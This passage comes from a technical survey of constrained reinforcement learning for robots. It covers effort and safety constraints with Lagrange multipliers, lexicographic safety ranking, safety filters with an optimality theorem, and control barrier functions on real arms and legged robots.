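*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that effort conflicts with every other goal, because the easiest way for a robot to save effort is to stay still. An untrained robot also cannot do the task yet, so Bohez and colleagues start the multiplier λ at its maximum. They also divide the expression by 1 + λ, so that the weights on task and effort always add up to one. Nearly all the weight is on the task at first, and it shifts to effort when the robot passes the required minimum. Without the division, λ could grow very large before the robot's first success and destabilise learning.

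A floor on average return would let a walking robot alternate between sprinting and standing still. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues gave every state *s* its own multiplier λ(*s*), which a neural network estimates, and required

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]\ge \bar R \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ the robot visits.}$$

*Q*<sub>r</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The floor therefore applies to the expected return from each state, not to the reward at each instant. The quadruped in the experiments acts 100 times a second, so with γ = 0.99 the return has an effective horizon of about one second. The robot can slow down briefly, but it can't stand still for several seconds and make up for it later.

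### Simulated benchmarks and a simulated quadruped

Bohez and colleagues first set a minimum reward of 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1, on three standard control tasks. They compared this with training on the task reward alone and training on the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control. Each cell gives the average reward and then the control penalty, over whole episodes.

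| Task | Floor of 0.9 | Task reward alone | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | 0.891 / 0.302 | 0.885 / 1.918 | 0.895 / 0.733 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.961 / 5.6 | 0.964 / 37.2 | 0.952 / 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.869 / 21.6 | 0.953 / 26.8 | 0.957 / 29.6 |

In the first two tasks, the control penalty fell with almost no loss of reward. The standing humanoid cut its penalty by 80% compared with the original reward, partly by placing its legs closer together. Walking involves a trade-off because the robot can save effort by slowing down. It lost about 9% of its reward while cutting the penalty by 20%.

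Two of the rewards in the first column are below 0.9 because the robots first have to swing the pole up or get to their feet. No method averaged 0.9 over the full pole task. In the second half of each episode, all the robots with a floor exceeded it, with the walker at 0.903. In some tasks, therefore, a fixed floor cannot be met at every state. Bohez and colleagues note that the floor could vary with the state, though they kept it fixed here.

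The next robot was a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped with two motors in each leg, on rough terrain that changed with every run. The reward was its forward speed, and the penalty was its power use in watts plus a term for legs hitting the body. The table shows the results for a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second. The robots with a fixed penalty weight earned no extra reward above that speed.

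| Training method | Average speed (m/s) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.5 m/s | 0.55 | 143 |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| Fixed weight 0.003 | 0.00 | 61 |

The quadruped trained to a minimum level of task success had a 43% lower penalty than the one trained with the best fixed weight that kept it moving. Some of that reduction came from walking more slowly, but the penalty per metre was still about 35% lower.

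Training did not find the least effort needed. The penalty was 127 with a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s but only 90 with a minimum of 0.3 m/s. A policy that meets the higher minimum also meets the lower one, so the slower robot's penalty was at least 37 higher than necessary. A single policy trained for all speeds up to 0.5 m/s did worse still, with a penalty of 361 at the top speed. At a required speed of 0.6 m/s, outside its training range, it was too slow and its penalty rose to 774, because its longer strides made its legs collide.

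*Sim-to-Real* (2018) had earlier trained a Minitaur with a fixed energy weight and reported that a wide range of weights worked. The two findings are compatible because that Minitaur was rewarded for running as fast as it could. When Bohez and colleagues removed the cap on useful speed, three of their four weights also produced a robot running at about 1.25 m/s. The weight becomes hard to choose when the designer wants a moderate speed.

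### Why multipliers for each state can be unstable

On the Minitaur, the speed swung widely around the target with a single multiplier but stayed close to it with the state-dependent one. Later work on safety costs found that the networks used to set state-dependent multipliers can themselves oscillate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it at safe places nearby, because the network gives similar states similar multipliers. Also, as the robot learns to avoid a hazard, the network is trained on it less often and can lose the penalty it learned there.

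The difference probably arises because neighbouring states need similar multipliers for walking speed, which changes smoothly from one state to the next, but can need very different ones at the sharp edge of a hazard.

Zhang and colleagues calculate a target value for each multiplier, max(λ(*s*) + ρ*F*(*s*), 0), and train the network to match it. *F*(*s*) is the expected future safety cost and ρ sets the strength of the correction. They also add a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, their method gave the best combination of return and safety among those they compared, with much smaller swings. Their convergence proof assumes that return is concave and cost convex in the policy, conditions that robot tasks do not generally satisfy.

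State-dependent multipliers can also serve as a warning. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a very high multiplier marks a state from which the robot cannot meet the constraint. Those experiments used a rule-of-thumb cut-off of 2. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same signal for a self-driving car.

### A real arm that must stay in view

The only physical robot that Bohez and colleagues trained was a Sawyer arm holding a small cube marked with visual tags. It had to move the cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera, with obstacles in between. Training optimised for reaching the target, subject to the cube being visible at least 95% of the time. The experiment therefore tested the algorithm on hardware, but did not test whether it saves effort.

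As expected, the arm met the visibility floor first, after about 200 training steps. Its reaching improved only after that and levelled off after about 2,500 steps. By the end, the weighting was about 80% on reaching and 20% on visibility. The arm followed the edges of the obstacles and turned its wrist to keep the tags facing the camera. Bohez and colleagues report learning curves for this task but no comparison against fixed weights. The policy did not receive the camera image and had to infer the obstacles' positions by trial and error, so it would have to learn again if they were moved.

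A floor of 95% also allows the cube to be out of view for up to 1.5 seconds in each 30-second episode. That hardly matters for a cube, but it would matter a lot if the camera were used to keep the arm from hitting someone.

### A real quadruped with a limit on tilting

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a real Minitaur with the limit on safety instead. The robot maximised its walking reward, and the constraint kept its body from tilting more than 15° forwards or backwards or 30° sideways. The safety signal was the margin left before the nearer limit,

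$$f=\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big),$$

and a single multiplier rose whenever the average margin fell below zero. This is a soft constraint. A robot that stands level half the time and pitches by 30° the other half has an average margin of zero and complies.

To keep the robot inside its training area, Ha and colleagues had it learn forward and backward walking together, always practising whichever direction led back to the centre. It learned both on flat ground in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and in the third someone freed the robot from a corner twice. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices, with 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces.

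In simulation, the constrained robot fell about 40 times while learning, compared with over 100 times without a safety term. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but a weight 100 times larger ruined the walking. The constraint worked without a search for the right weight, which would itself cause many falls on a real robot.

A minimum level of task performance would have been a poor constraint for this robot. Training under such a constraint starts with almost all the weight on the task, when the robot is still clumsy and caution matters most. In a simulator, those early falls do no physical damage.

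### Later ways to save effort

Newer methods avoid having to choose a floor by hand. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, describe a 2024 method by Mahankali and others that trains a second policy on the task alone and keeps the energy-saving policy's return close to it. Their own method, PEGrad, needs only one policy. At each update it computes the gradient *g*<sub>R</sub> for the task and *g*<sub>E</sub> for energy, and removes from the second whatever would affect the first:

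$$g_E^{\perp}=g_E-\frac{g_R\cdot g_E}{g_R\cdot g_R}\,g_R.$$

For small steps, the remaining change saves energy without altering the return.

In simulation, PEGrad reduced motor torque by 64% on average at a similar return. On a real Unitree Go2 quadruped, it drew about 20% less current when walking than a policy with a hand-tuned energy weight, though it was no better when standing. Saving energy did not always make the robot safer. In earlier attempts without a reward for natural-looking movement, one policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two, and Peri and colleagues considered some of the resulting gaits unsafe to transfer to hardware. But a policy trained with no energy term took such large jumps on the real robot that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

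*ECO* (2026) returns to the other arrangement, training a real humanoid to walk with a limit on energy use. Unlike a penalty weight, this limit has a physical meaning, but the designers still have to search for the right value by adjusting it step by step.

### LexiSafe: safety first, from recorded data

When two goals conflict, a designer can also rank them. In a *lexicographic* ordering, the second goal matters only when choosing between options that are equally good on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that Skalse and colleagues' algorithms for such orderings have convergence proofs but do not guarantee safety during learning.

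*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids dangerous trials by training a policy only on recorded data. In the first stage, the policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a low future safety cost. In the second stage, the same network continues training for high reward, with a Lagrange multiplier on the safety cost. In both stages, the policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour because the data contain little information about other actions.

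LexiSafe is less strict than its name suggests, because its second stage accepts any policy within the safety budget. It therefore aims at the same optimum as an ordinary CMDP, except that it must also stay close to the data. A strict lexicographic ordering would choose the policy with the lowest possible safety cost, which in the two-route example means never taking the fast route.

Yang and colleagues prove one bound for safety and one for performance. With high probability,

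$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}})\le d+O(c_m B),\qquad J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_{\text{perf}})\le O(r_m B),$$

$$B=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,nL\log n}{N}},$$

leaving out a small term for the confidence level. Here *d* is the safety budget, *c*<sub>m</sub> and *r*<sub>m</sub> are the largest cost and reward per step, *n* is the number of network weights, *L* the number of layers and *N* the number of recorded steps. *C*, which can differ between the two bounds, measures coverage. If the learned policy relies on a situation 50 times as often as it occurs in the data, *C* is at least 50. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps the robot looks ahead takes sixteen times as much.

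The first bound covers π<sub>safe</sub>, the policy after stage one, and the second covers π<sub>perf</sub>, the final policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the network stays safe during stage two and support this with experiments, but they have no theorem that limits the safety cost of the final policy, which is the one the robot would use. The proof also treats an error that is small on average over the data as if it were small in every situation. This step can fail in rare situations, where accidents are especially likely to go unrecorded.

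The bounds are also very loose, a possibility Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They used γ = 0.995. With that value, a three-layer network of 20,000 weights, perfect coverage and a hidden constant of 1, it would take about 24 billion recorded steps to bring the safety bound below the highest cost any policy could incur.

In simulation, LexiSafe and two competing methods, LSPC-O and FISOR, stayed within the safety budget on all 12 tasks in LexiSafe's main comparison. On average, LexiSafe scored 0.69 on a normalised reward scale and used 56% of the budget, LSPC-O scored 0.63 and used 20%, and FISOR scored 0.42 and used 6%. LexiSafe thus achieved the highest reward by using more of the permitted risk, which is reasonable if the budget is right.

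The ranking is more useful when there are several kinds of harm. In a driving simulator, a version of LexiSafe first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then improved its driving reward while keeping both within limits. A single weighted sum did not achieve this at any crash weight tested, from 10 to 5,000.

### When the floor cannot be met safely

Where people could be hurt, the safety limit should come first, and a floor on the task can come second.

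A minimum level of task success, or a similar requirement, is often needed alongside safety limits because a robot can be safe without doing anything useful. In one simulated task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a method cut the safety cost by 88% but failed the task completely. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) added a success requirement to several behavioural limits for simulated video-game characters. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this requirement as reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. The requirement helped the characters start improving at the task before they had satisfied all the other limits, instead of settling into compliant behaviour that was hard to leave.

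A floor is dangerous when it is higher than any safe policy can reach. In the two-route example, the floor of 9 forced the robot to collide almost four times as often as the 1% budget allows. If the designer only minimises risk, training gives no sign of failure, because the algorithm has solved the problem it was given.

If the floor and the safety budget are both constraints and they conflict, no solution exists, and at least one multiplier keeps rising. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where a constraint stayed unmet for a long time and its multiplier grew without limit until learning collapsed. Normalising the multipliers, as Roy and colleagues do, keeps the updates stable but does not remove the conflict. The robot's learned behaviour is then a compromise that may break the safety limit.

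If safety is ranked first and the two requirements conflict, the robot falls short of the minimum task performance instead of exceeding its safety budget. The designer then discovers the conflict because the robot is too slow or fails too often, which is much better than discovering it through unsafe behaviour. To avoid the conflict, the designer can first train a policy within the safety budget, then set the minimum no higher than the return that policy achieves. This minimum may be lower than necessary if the policy is suboptimal, but at least one known policy meets both requirements.

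## A simulated car whose unsafe actions are overridden

The methods so far teach the policy itself to be safe. A *safety filter* instead replaces the policy's unsafe actions before they reach the motors, so the policy only has to learn the task.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding a robot's unsafe actions with an ideal filter does not reduce its performance below that of the best safe policy. The paper also tests the idea on a simulated car.

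### What a filter has to know

A filter that only checks for an immediate collision acts too late. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test problem in which a vehicle on a line must stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. At position 0.4 and speed 1, heading right, the vehicle needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it can stop at 0.9. At position 0.6 and the same speed, it is still inside the permitted zone but can't stop before 1.1, so no action will keep it inside.

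Oh and colleagues' definitions separate these two situations. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, those with *g*(*s*) < 0, where *g* is a safety margin. On the line, *g* is 1 minus the distance from the centre. A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if a robot inside it can always choose actions that keep it inside. The *maximal controlled-invariant safe set*, Ω\*, is the largest such set that contains no failure states. For a vehicle moving right at speed *v*, it consists of the permitted positions *p* with *p* + *v*²/2 ≤ 1. From any state outside Ω\*, every policy has some chance of failing.

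It matters that the set is maximal, because a smaller controlled-invariant set can restrict the vehicle more than safety requires. For example, the states in which the vehicle stands still form a controlled-invariant set, because it can stay there by not accelerating. A filter that enforced this set would be completely safe but would never let the vehicle move.

An action is safe in state *s* if every state it might lead to lies in Ω\*. With *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) for the set of these actions, a *perfect filter* φ satisfies two conditions for every state in Ω\*:

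$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every action } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter always outputs a safe action and never changes one that was already safe. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the filter may substitute the nearest safe action or switch to a cautious fallback policy that brakes hard.

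### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues proved three results about a robot that learns with a perfect filter switched on, treating the filter as part of its environment. They assumed that the robot starts every episode in Ω\*, that the rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the environment do not change over time.

- **Safety:** The robot stays in Ω\* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
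- **Convergence:** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter on.
- **Optimality:** If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered world, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

Safety follows directly from the definition of the filter. The proof of optimality compares two ways of calculating the value *V* of a state, which is the best return available from there:

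$$\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}.$$

On the left side of the equation, the robot may propose any action and the filter replaces unsafe ones, while on the right it may choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because every proposal ends up as a safe action, and the robot can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Only one set of values satisfies such an equation, since each round of the calculation shrinks the difference between any two sets by the factor γ. The best return is therefore the same in both settings. A given policy also has the same return in both, because the same actions reach the motors, so its distance from the best return is the same too.

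This result eliminates the suboptimality gap, but the constraint still reduces performance. In the two-route example, a perfect filter sends the robot down the slow route every time it attempts the fast one, so the robot has no gap but still earns 4 less than a robot with no constraint. Oh and colleagues write that the "perceived safety-performance tradeoff is not inherent", which is true only in comparison with other safe policies.

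The convergence claim is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the filter only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already has, and only if the robot still explores enough with the filter on. Simple Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every state and action, has such a guarantee, but large neural networks generally do not. The safety claim requires disturbances to have a known limit. If a gust of any strength is possible, however unlikely, a flying robot may have no state from which it is certain to stay safe, in which case Ω\* is empty.

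### Filters that are too strict or too loose

The simulated car moves along a line, and its best safe return can be calculated from the physics. This makes it a good test of the theorem, because the best safe return is unknown for most robot tasks. The reward is minus the distance to the nearer of two targets, at −2 and 2, so returns are negative. Both targets lie outside the permitted zone, so under the best safe policy the car drives to the edge of the zone and stays there. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train policies behind several filters.

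| Controller | Return | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, from the known physics | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind a filter that is too strict | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained behind a filter that is too loose | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the gap is 0.03, as the theorem predicts. An unsafe policy earned −187.46, so the constraint itself lowers performance by at least 32, far more than the gap.

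The strict and loose filters are both simplified *control barrier functions*, which slow a robot down as it nears the edge of a safe set. They limit the vehicle's speed to a fixed multiple of its distance from the edge, ignoring how quickly it can brake. At a distance of 0.5, the vehicle can still stop from a speed of 1, but the strict filter, with a multiple of 0.5, limits it to 0.25, while the loose filter, with a multiple of 3, allows 1.5.

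The strict filter lowers performance by 22 points. More training would not recover this loss, because the learned policy is already close to the best that the filter allows, and the filter blocks much safe behaviour. The theorem does not rule out this loss, because it applies only to a filter that enforces the whole of Ω\*.

FAITH learns its filter from experience, without a model of the robot. One network, *Q*<sub>h</sub>, predicts the worst violation that will follow an action even if the robot does its best afterwards, with positive values meaning a violation. A second network turns the proposed action *a* into the executed action *a*′ by minimising

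$$\lVert a'-a\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a')+\delta\big),$$

where δ is a safety margin and λ is large. If a safe action exists, the network looks for the one closest to the proposal. If none exists, it moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The theorem does not cover that second case, though it is common enough. About one in twelve of the random starting states on the line (350 of 4,096) was already beyond saving. From those, FAITH overshot the edge by 0.15 on average, the same as the best possible controller.

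Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem gives no guarantee for their learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one. The approximation failed badly with λ at a quarter of its usual maximum, when the share of safe runs on the line fell from 100% to 0.01%.

### Tests on the car

Oh and colleagues tested their filters on a car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks. In both tasks, a square wall surrounds the car, and crossing it is a failure. Circle rewards fast driving. Goal adds four pillars, and hitting one is also a failure. The target and pillars stayed in the same place in every episode, which made Goal easier than the benchmark's usual version.

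Exact methods for calculating Ω\* stop working beyond about six state dimensions, and this car's observations contain 40 numbers in Circle and 72 in Goal. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, together with a network that estimates how safe each state is. They used these to build two filters.

*Value-based monitoring* allows the proposed action if the network's estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. This is quick, but an error in the estimate can let an unsafe action through.

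*Rollout-based monitoring* simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. The filter accepts the action only if the car safely comes to a near standstill within those steps. A stationary car can't hit a wall, so every accepted action comes with a complete safe plan. If the next proposal fails the check, the car can continue with that plan. This works even if the fallback policy is mediocre, as long as the simulation matches the car.

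Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, trained the task policy behind both filters. The filtered policies were compared with SAC without a filter and with CPO, the trust-region method for learning within a safety budget.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. In Goal, the two filters led to almost the same return as SAC alone, while CPO was far behind and caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after its extra training. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because fast driving near the wall often ends in a crash, and the filter keeps the learner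 from wasting attempts that way.

These results show that a filter need not hold back learning. However, the SAC runs without a filter ended at the first violation, so that policy also had a strong reason to avoid crashes. We therefore can't use its return to judge how well an unrestricted car could perform, or conclude that safety doesn't reduce performance.

The results also test the theorem only partly. The rollout-based filter is safe but not perfect, because it rejects any action from which its fallback policy can't stop the car, even if a better policy could. Its high return in Circle shows that the other policies had a suboptimality gap there, but its own gap is unknown.

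The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. Training the safety networks took another 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training the task policy. A designer can reuse the safety networks for several tasks if the robot and the failure set stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on a similar Circle task. A new policy trained with their finished filter in place had no violations and a return of 18.5, compared with 19.2 for the policy that had learned alongside the filter.

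Their simulated humanoid gives a better idea of how much the constraint reduces task performance. The robot had to walk without entering areas that represented people. With the filter, the share of safe runs rose from 80.4% to 99.95%, and the return was 97% of that of a policy without safety terms. When something pushed the robot at the start, the share of safe runs rose from 22% to 85%, but the return fell by 35%, partly because the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

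### When the filter would interrupt the best policy

An imperfect filter will sometimes override even the best safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) bounds the resulting loss in performance. During training, the method hands control to a backup policy whenever a proposed action is riskier than the backup's choice by more than a set threshold. The learner treats each intervention as the end of the episode and receives a penalty of 1. After training, the robot runs without the filter.

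If π̂ is the learned policy and π\* is any policy chosen for comparison, such as the best safe one, then

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the distance between the learned policy and the best one in the modified training problem. *P* measures how likely the filter is to interrupt π\*:

$$P=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr\big(\text{an interruption within the first } h \text{ steps}\big).$$

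With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. Ignoring ε, the loss is at most 2 points when *P* = 0.01. When *P* = 0.5, the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed the full range of returns.

Wagener and colleagues also proved a bound about half as large, with 1 + 1/(1 − γ) in place of 2/(1 − γ). The loss is then at most 101*P*, or 1.01 points for *P* = 0.01 and 50.5 for *P* = 0.5. This bound stops being informative only when *P* reaches about 0.99.

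The factor of 101 comes from ending a run of π\* at the first interruption, which loses at most 100 in later reward and adds a penalty of 1. The learned policy does at least as well as this shortened π\*, to within ε. Its return in the real task is at least as high as in the training problem, where interruptions are penalised.

One early interruption counts against the whole rest of the run, so *P* can be much larger than the share of steps with an interruption. If the filter has a 1% chance of interrupting π\* at each step, *P* is about 0.5. For *P* to be 0.01, that chance must be about one in 10,000. The bound is therefore useful only for filters that almost never interrupt a good policy.

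The actual loss can be much smaller, because a filter that corrects one action and then returns control doesn't eliminate all later reward. The strict filter on the line would interrupt the best policy on most runs, yet the policy trained with it still came within about 10% of the best safe return. A perfect filter never interrupts the best safe policy, so *P* is zero and the loss is at most ε, which agrees with Oh and colleagues.

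Running without the filter also requires a safety guarantee for the policy itself, and this guarantee is useful only if the policy is very close to optimal. At γ = 0.99, the policy's failure probability may exceed the backup's by up to ε plus 100 times the intervention threshold. Since ε is measured in points of return, a policy 1 point short of the best could fail every time and still satisfy the bound. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 divides the ε term by 100 but increases the limit on lost return from 101*P* to 200*P*.

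In the experiments, a simulated half-cheetah had to keep one body part within a range of heights. With a simple filter that checked only the predicted height after the next action, the robot never left that range during training, but it was consistently unsafe once Wagener and colleagues removed the filter. They think the filter probably left some states with no permitted action, so the robot could not learn to avoid interruptions. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the filter. Leaving the filter on is more cautious. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained behind a filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee.

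### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Designers can also add a filter to a policy that learned without one, which is convenient but can work badly. The policy may steer towards a wall, the filter turns the car away, and the policy steers back again. Oh and colleagues call this "chattering". *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* describes how frequent corrections can take a robot far from its intended path, since the filter prioritises the constraint over the task.

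On the Circle task, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained with the filter in place scored 19.2. A policy whose training did not account for the filter scored 9.0 when run with it, and 1.6% of its runs contained a violation.

One problem is that the safe action closest to the policy's choice is often not the best safe action, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Suppose a car does best at 2 metres per second while turning at 2 radians per second, following a circle of radius 1 metre. If the filter limits its speed to 1 metre per second but not its turning rate, the radius shrinks to half a metre and the car leaves its path. The best safe command also halves the turning rate, which keeps the radius at 1 metre.

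For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the correction and choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value. Training with the filter on also solves the problem in principle. The car can keep proposing 2 metres per second, as long as it learns to halve its turning rate. The theorem covers this case but gives no guarantee for a policy that is optimal without the filter.

However, training with the filter does not necessarily end chattering. A policy learns to avoid chattering only if it lowers the return. If the reward ignores jerky motion and wear on the motors, an optimal policy can keep triggering the filter.

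When retraining is not an option, the filter can take into account how much a correction now will lead to further corrections later, as *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes. The robot stays in the safe set even if the learned estimate of these later corrections is poor, provided that a safe action always exists and the filter can solve its optimisation problem. The performance guarantee is weaker, because the bound depends on how much slack the filter turns out to need during the run.

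### Why learning can stall behind a filter

A filter can hide the differences between actions from the learner. If the speed limit is 1 metre per second, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 all lead to the same motion and the same reward. Suppose the best speed for a bend is 0.6 and the policy proposes 3. Small changes to the proposal don't change the reward, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps gets no signal to slow down. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The best policy is still the one that the theorem describes, but the algorithm may never reach it.

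They compared two ways of training with a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other builds it into the policy network, so that the algorithm can calculate how each proposed action affects the executed one. Both have the same optimum, and their updates are also identical for algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states.

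The two versions differ when the policy is deterministic. In the built-in version, the calculated effect of moving a proposal towards or away from the boundary is exactly zero. In the environment version, the learner has to estimate this effect from data, and small errors in the estimate can be enough to keep the proposal moving. In tests on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each, the environment version did better on three, and several runs with the built-in filter failed to converge.

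A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This trains the policy to move its proposed actions back towards the safe set. The penalty greatly improved pendulum and quadrotor balancing with the random-action algorithm, but slightly reduced the return in a navigation task where the best safe path runs close to obstacles.

The penalty need not change which policy is best, since an optimal policy can propose only safe actions and never incur it. But a policy that varies its actions at random will sometimes propose unsafe ones. It can reduce the resulting penalties by keeping further from the obstacles, which may explain the lower return. With deterministic policies, penalties or similar corrections also improved the built-in filter enough to match or beat the environment version, though the built-in filter needed 3 to 12 times as much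 computing time.

The learner must also record which action the policy proposed. Gros and colleagues showed that, for policies that choose actions at random, the update must combine the probability of the proposed action with the return that followed from the executed one. If the algorithm records the executed action as the policy's own choice, the policy gradient is generally wrong. Treating the filter as part of the environment avoids this mistake, because the learner's data then contain only its own proposals and their results.

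### Filters against an opponent

The theorem covers one robot in surroundings that follow fixed rules. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to two competing robots, where the safety of one robot's actions depends on what the other does. Each robot's filter must keep it safe against every move its opponent could make. If the filters are perfect and neither robot can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the real game.

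They tested a learned version in a simulated game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. It won more often than eight other safe learning methods. The proof about performance assumes that both robots take only safe actions, so it does not cover an opponent that risks a crash. Guarding against every possible move also means fewer actions count as safe, which can increase the performance loss from the constraint even when the filter is perfect.

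## Real arms and legged robots with an enforced safety layer

The filters on the simulated car used exact measurements, and their commands took effect immediately. A real robot's motors have limited torque, its sensors and computers add delay, and its model often has the wrong masses. A safety layer on hardware therefore has to intervene early enough for the motors to respond and allow for errors in its model.

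### A joint approaching its limit

The strict and loose filters on the simulated car were simple control barrier functions. In general, such a function *h* is positive while the robot is inside the permitted region, zero at the edge and negative outside, and it must obey

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h* and α is a positive constant. At the edge the permitted rate of fall is zero, so a robot that starts inside and always obeys the inequality stays inside.

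For a joint at angle *q* with an upper limit *q*<sub>max</sub>, *h* is the remaining distance, *q*<sub>max</sub> − *q*. The inequality caps the joint's speed at α times that distance, as the filters did for the car.

But motors can't change a joint's speed instantly, so the layer has to limit acceleration instead. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use the rule

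$$\ddot q \;\le\; -\lambda\,\dot q+\frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_{\max}-q),$$

where λ sets how late and how hard the joint brakes, and ζ, which is at least 1, adds damping. Take λ = 10 and ζ = 1, and a joint moving towards its limit at 1 rad/s. At 0.5 radians from the limit, it may still speed up by 2.5 rad/s². At 0.4 radians it may no longer speed up, and at 0.2 radians it must brake at 5 rad/s² or more, whatever the policy proposes. If it brakes exactly that hard from then on, the remaining distance shrinks as 0.2e<sup>−5*t*</sup> and never reaches zero.

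This rule works only if the joint's speed in rad/s is at most five times the distance left in radians when the layer takes over. At 2 rad/s with 0.2 radians left, the joint would overshoot by about 0.03 radians. A joint that starts below this speed limit stays below it, so the layer has to run from the beginning and not only in emergencies.

The rule also restricts the joint more than the physics requires. A motor that can brake at 20 rad/s² needs only 0.025 radians to stop from 1 rad/s, but the joint has to start braking 0.4 radians before its limit. A larger λ lets the joint brake later, but it must then brake harder, which may exceed what the motor can do.

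If the model has errors, the safety layer can no longer guarantee that the joint stays within its limits, but it still bounds how far the joint can exceed them. Suppose the joint's true acceleration can differ from the calculated one by up to 2 rad/s². With the values above, the joint may pass its position limit by up to 2/25 = 0.08 radians, or about 4.6°. Under a similar rule for joint speed, it may exceed its speed limit by up to 2/10 = 0.2 rad/s. A designer who knows the size of the error can tighten the limits by these amounts.

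### Correcting a trained policy on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues placed their layer between a finished policy and the motors. At every control step it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes target positions for the joints, and a standard controller converts them into torques.
2. The layer looks for the accelerations that come closest to the policy's proposal while respecting every limit on joint position, joint speed, torque and the distance between the robot's own parts.
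3. A model of the robot converts these accelerations back into torques. It includes an estimate of forces that the model does not otherwise explain, such as contacts and errors in the masses.

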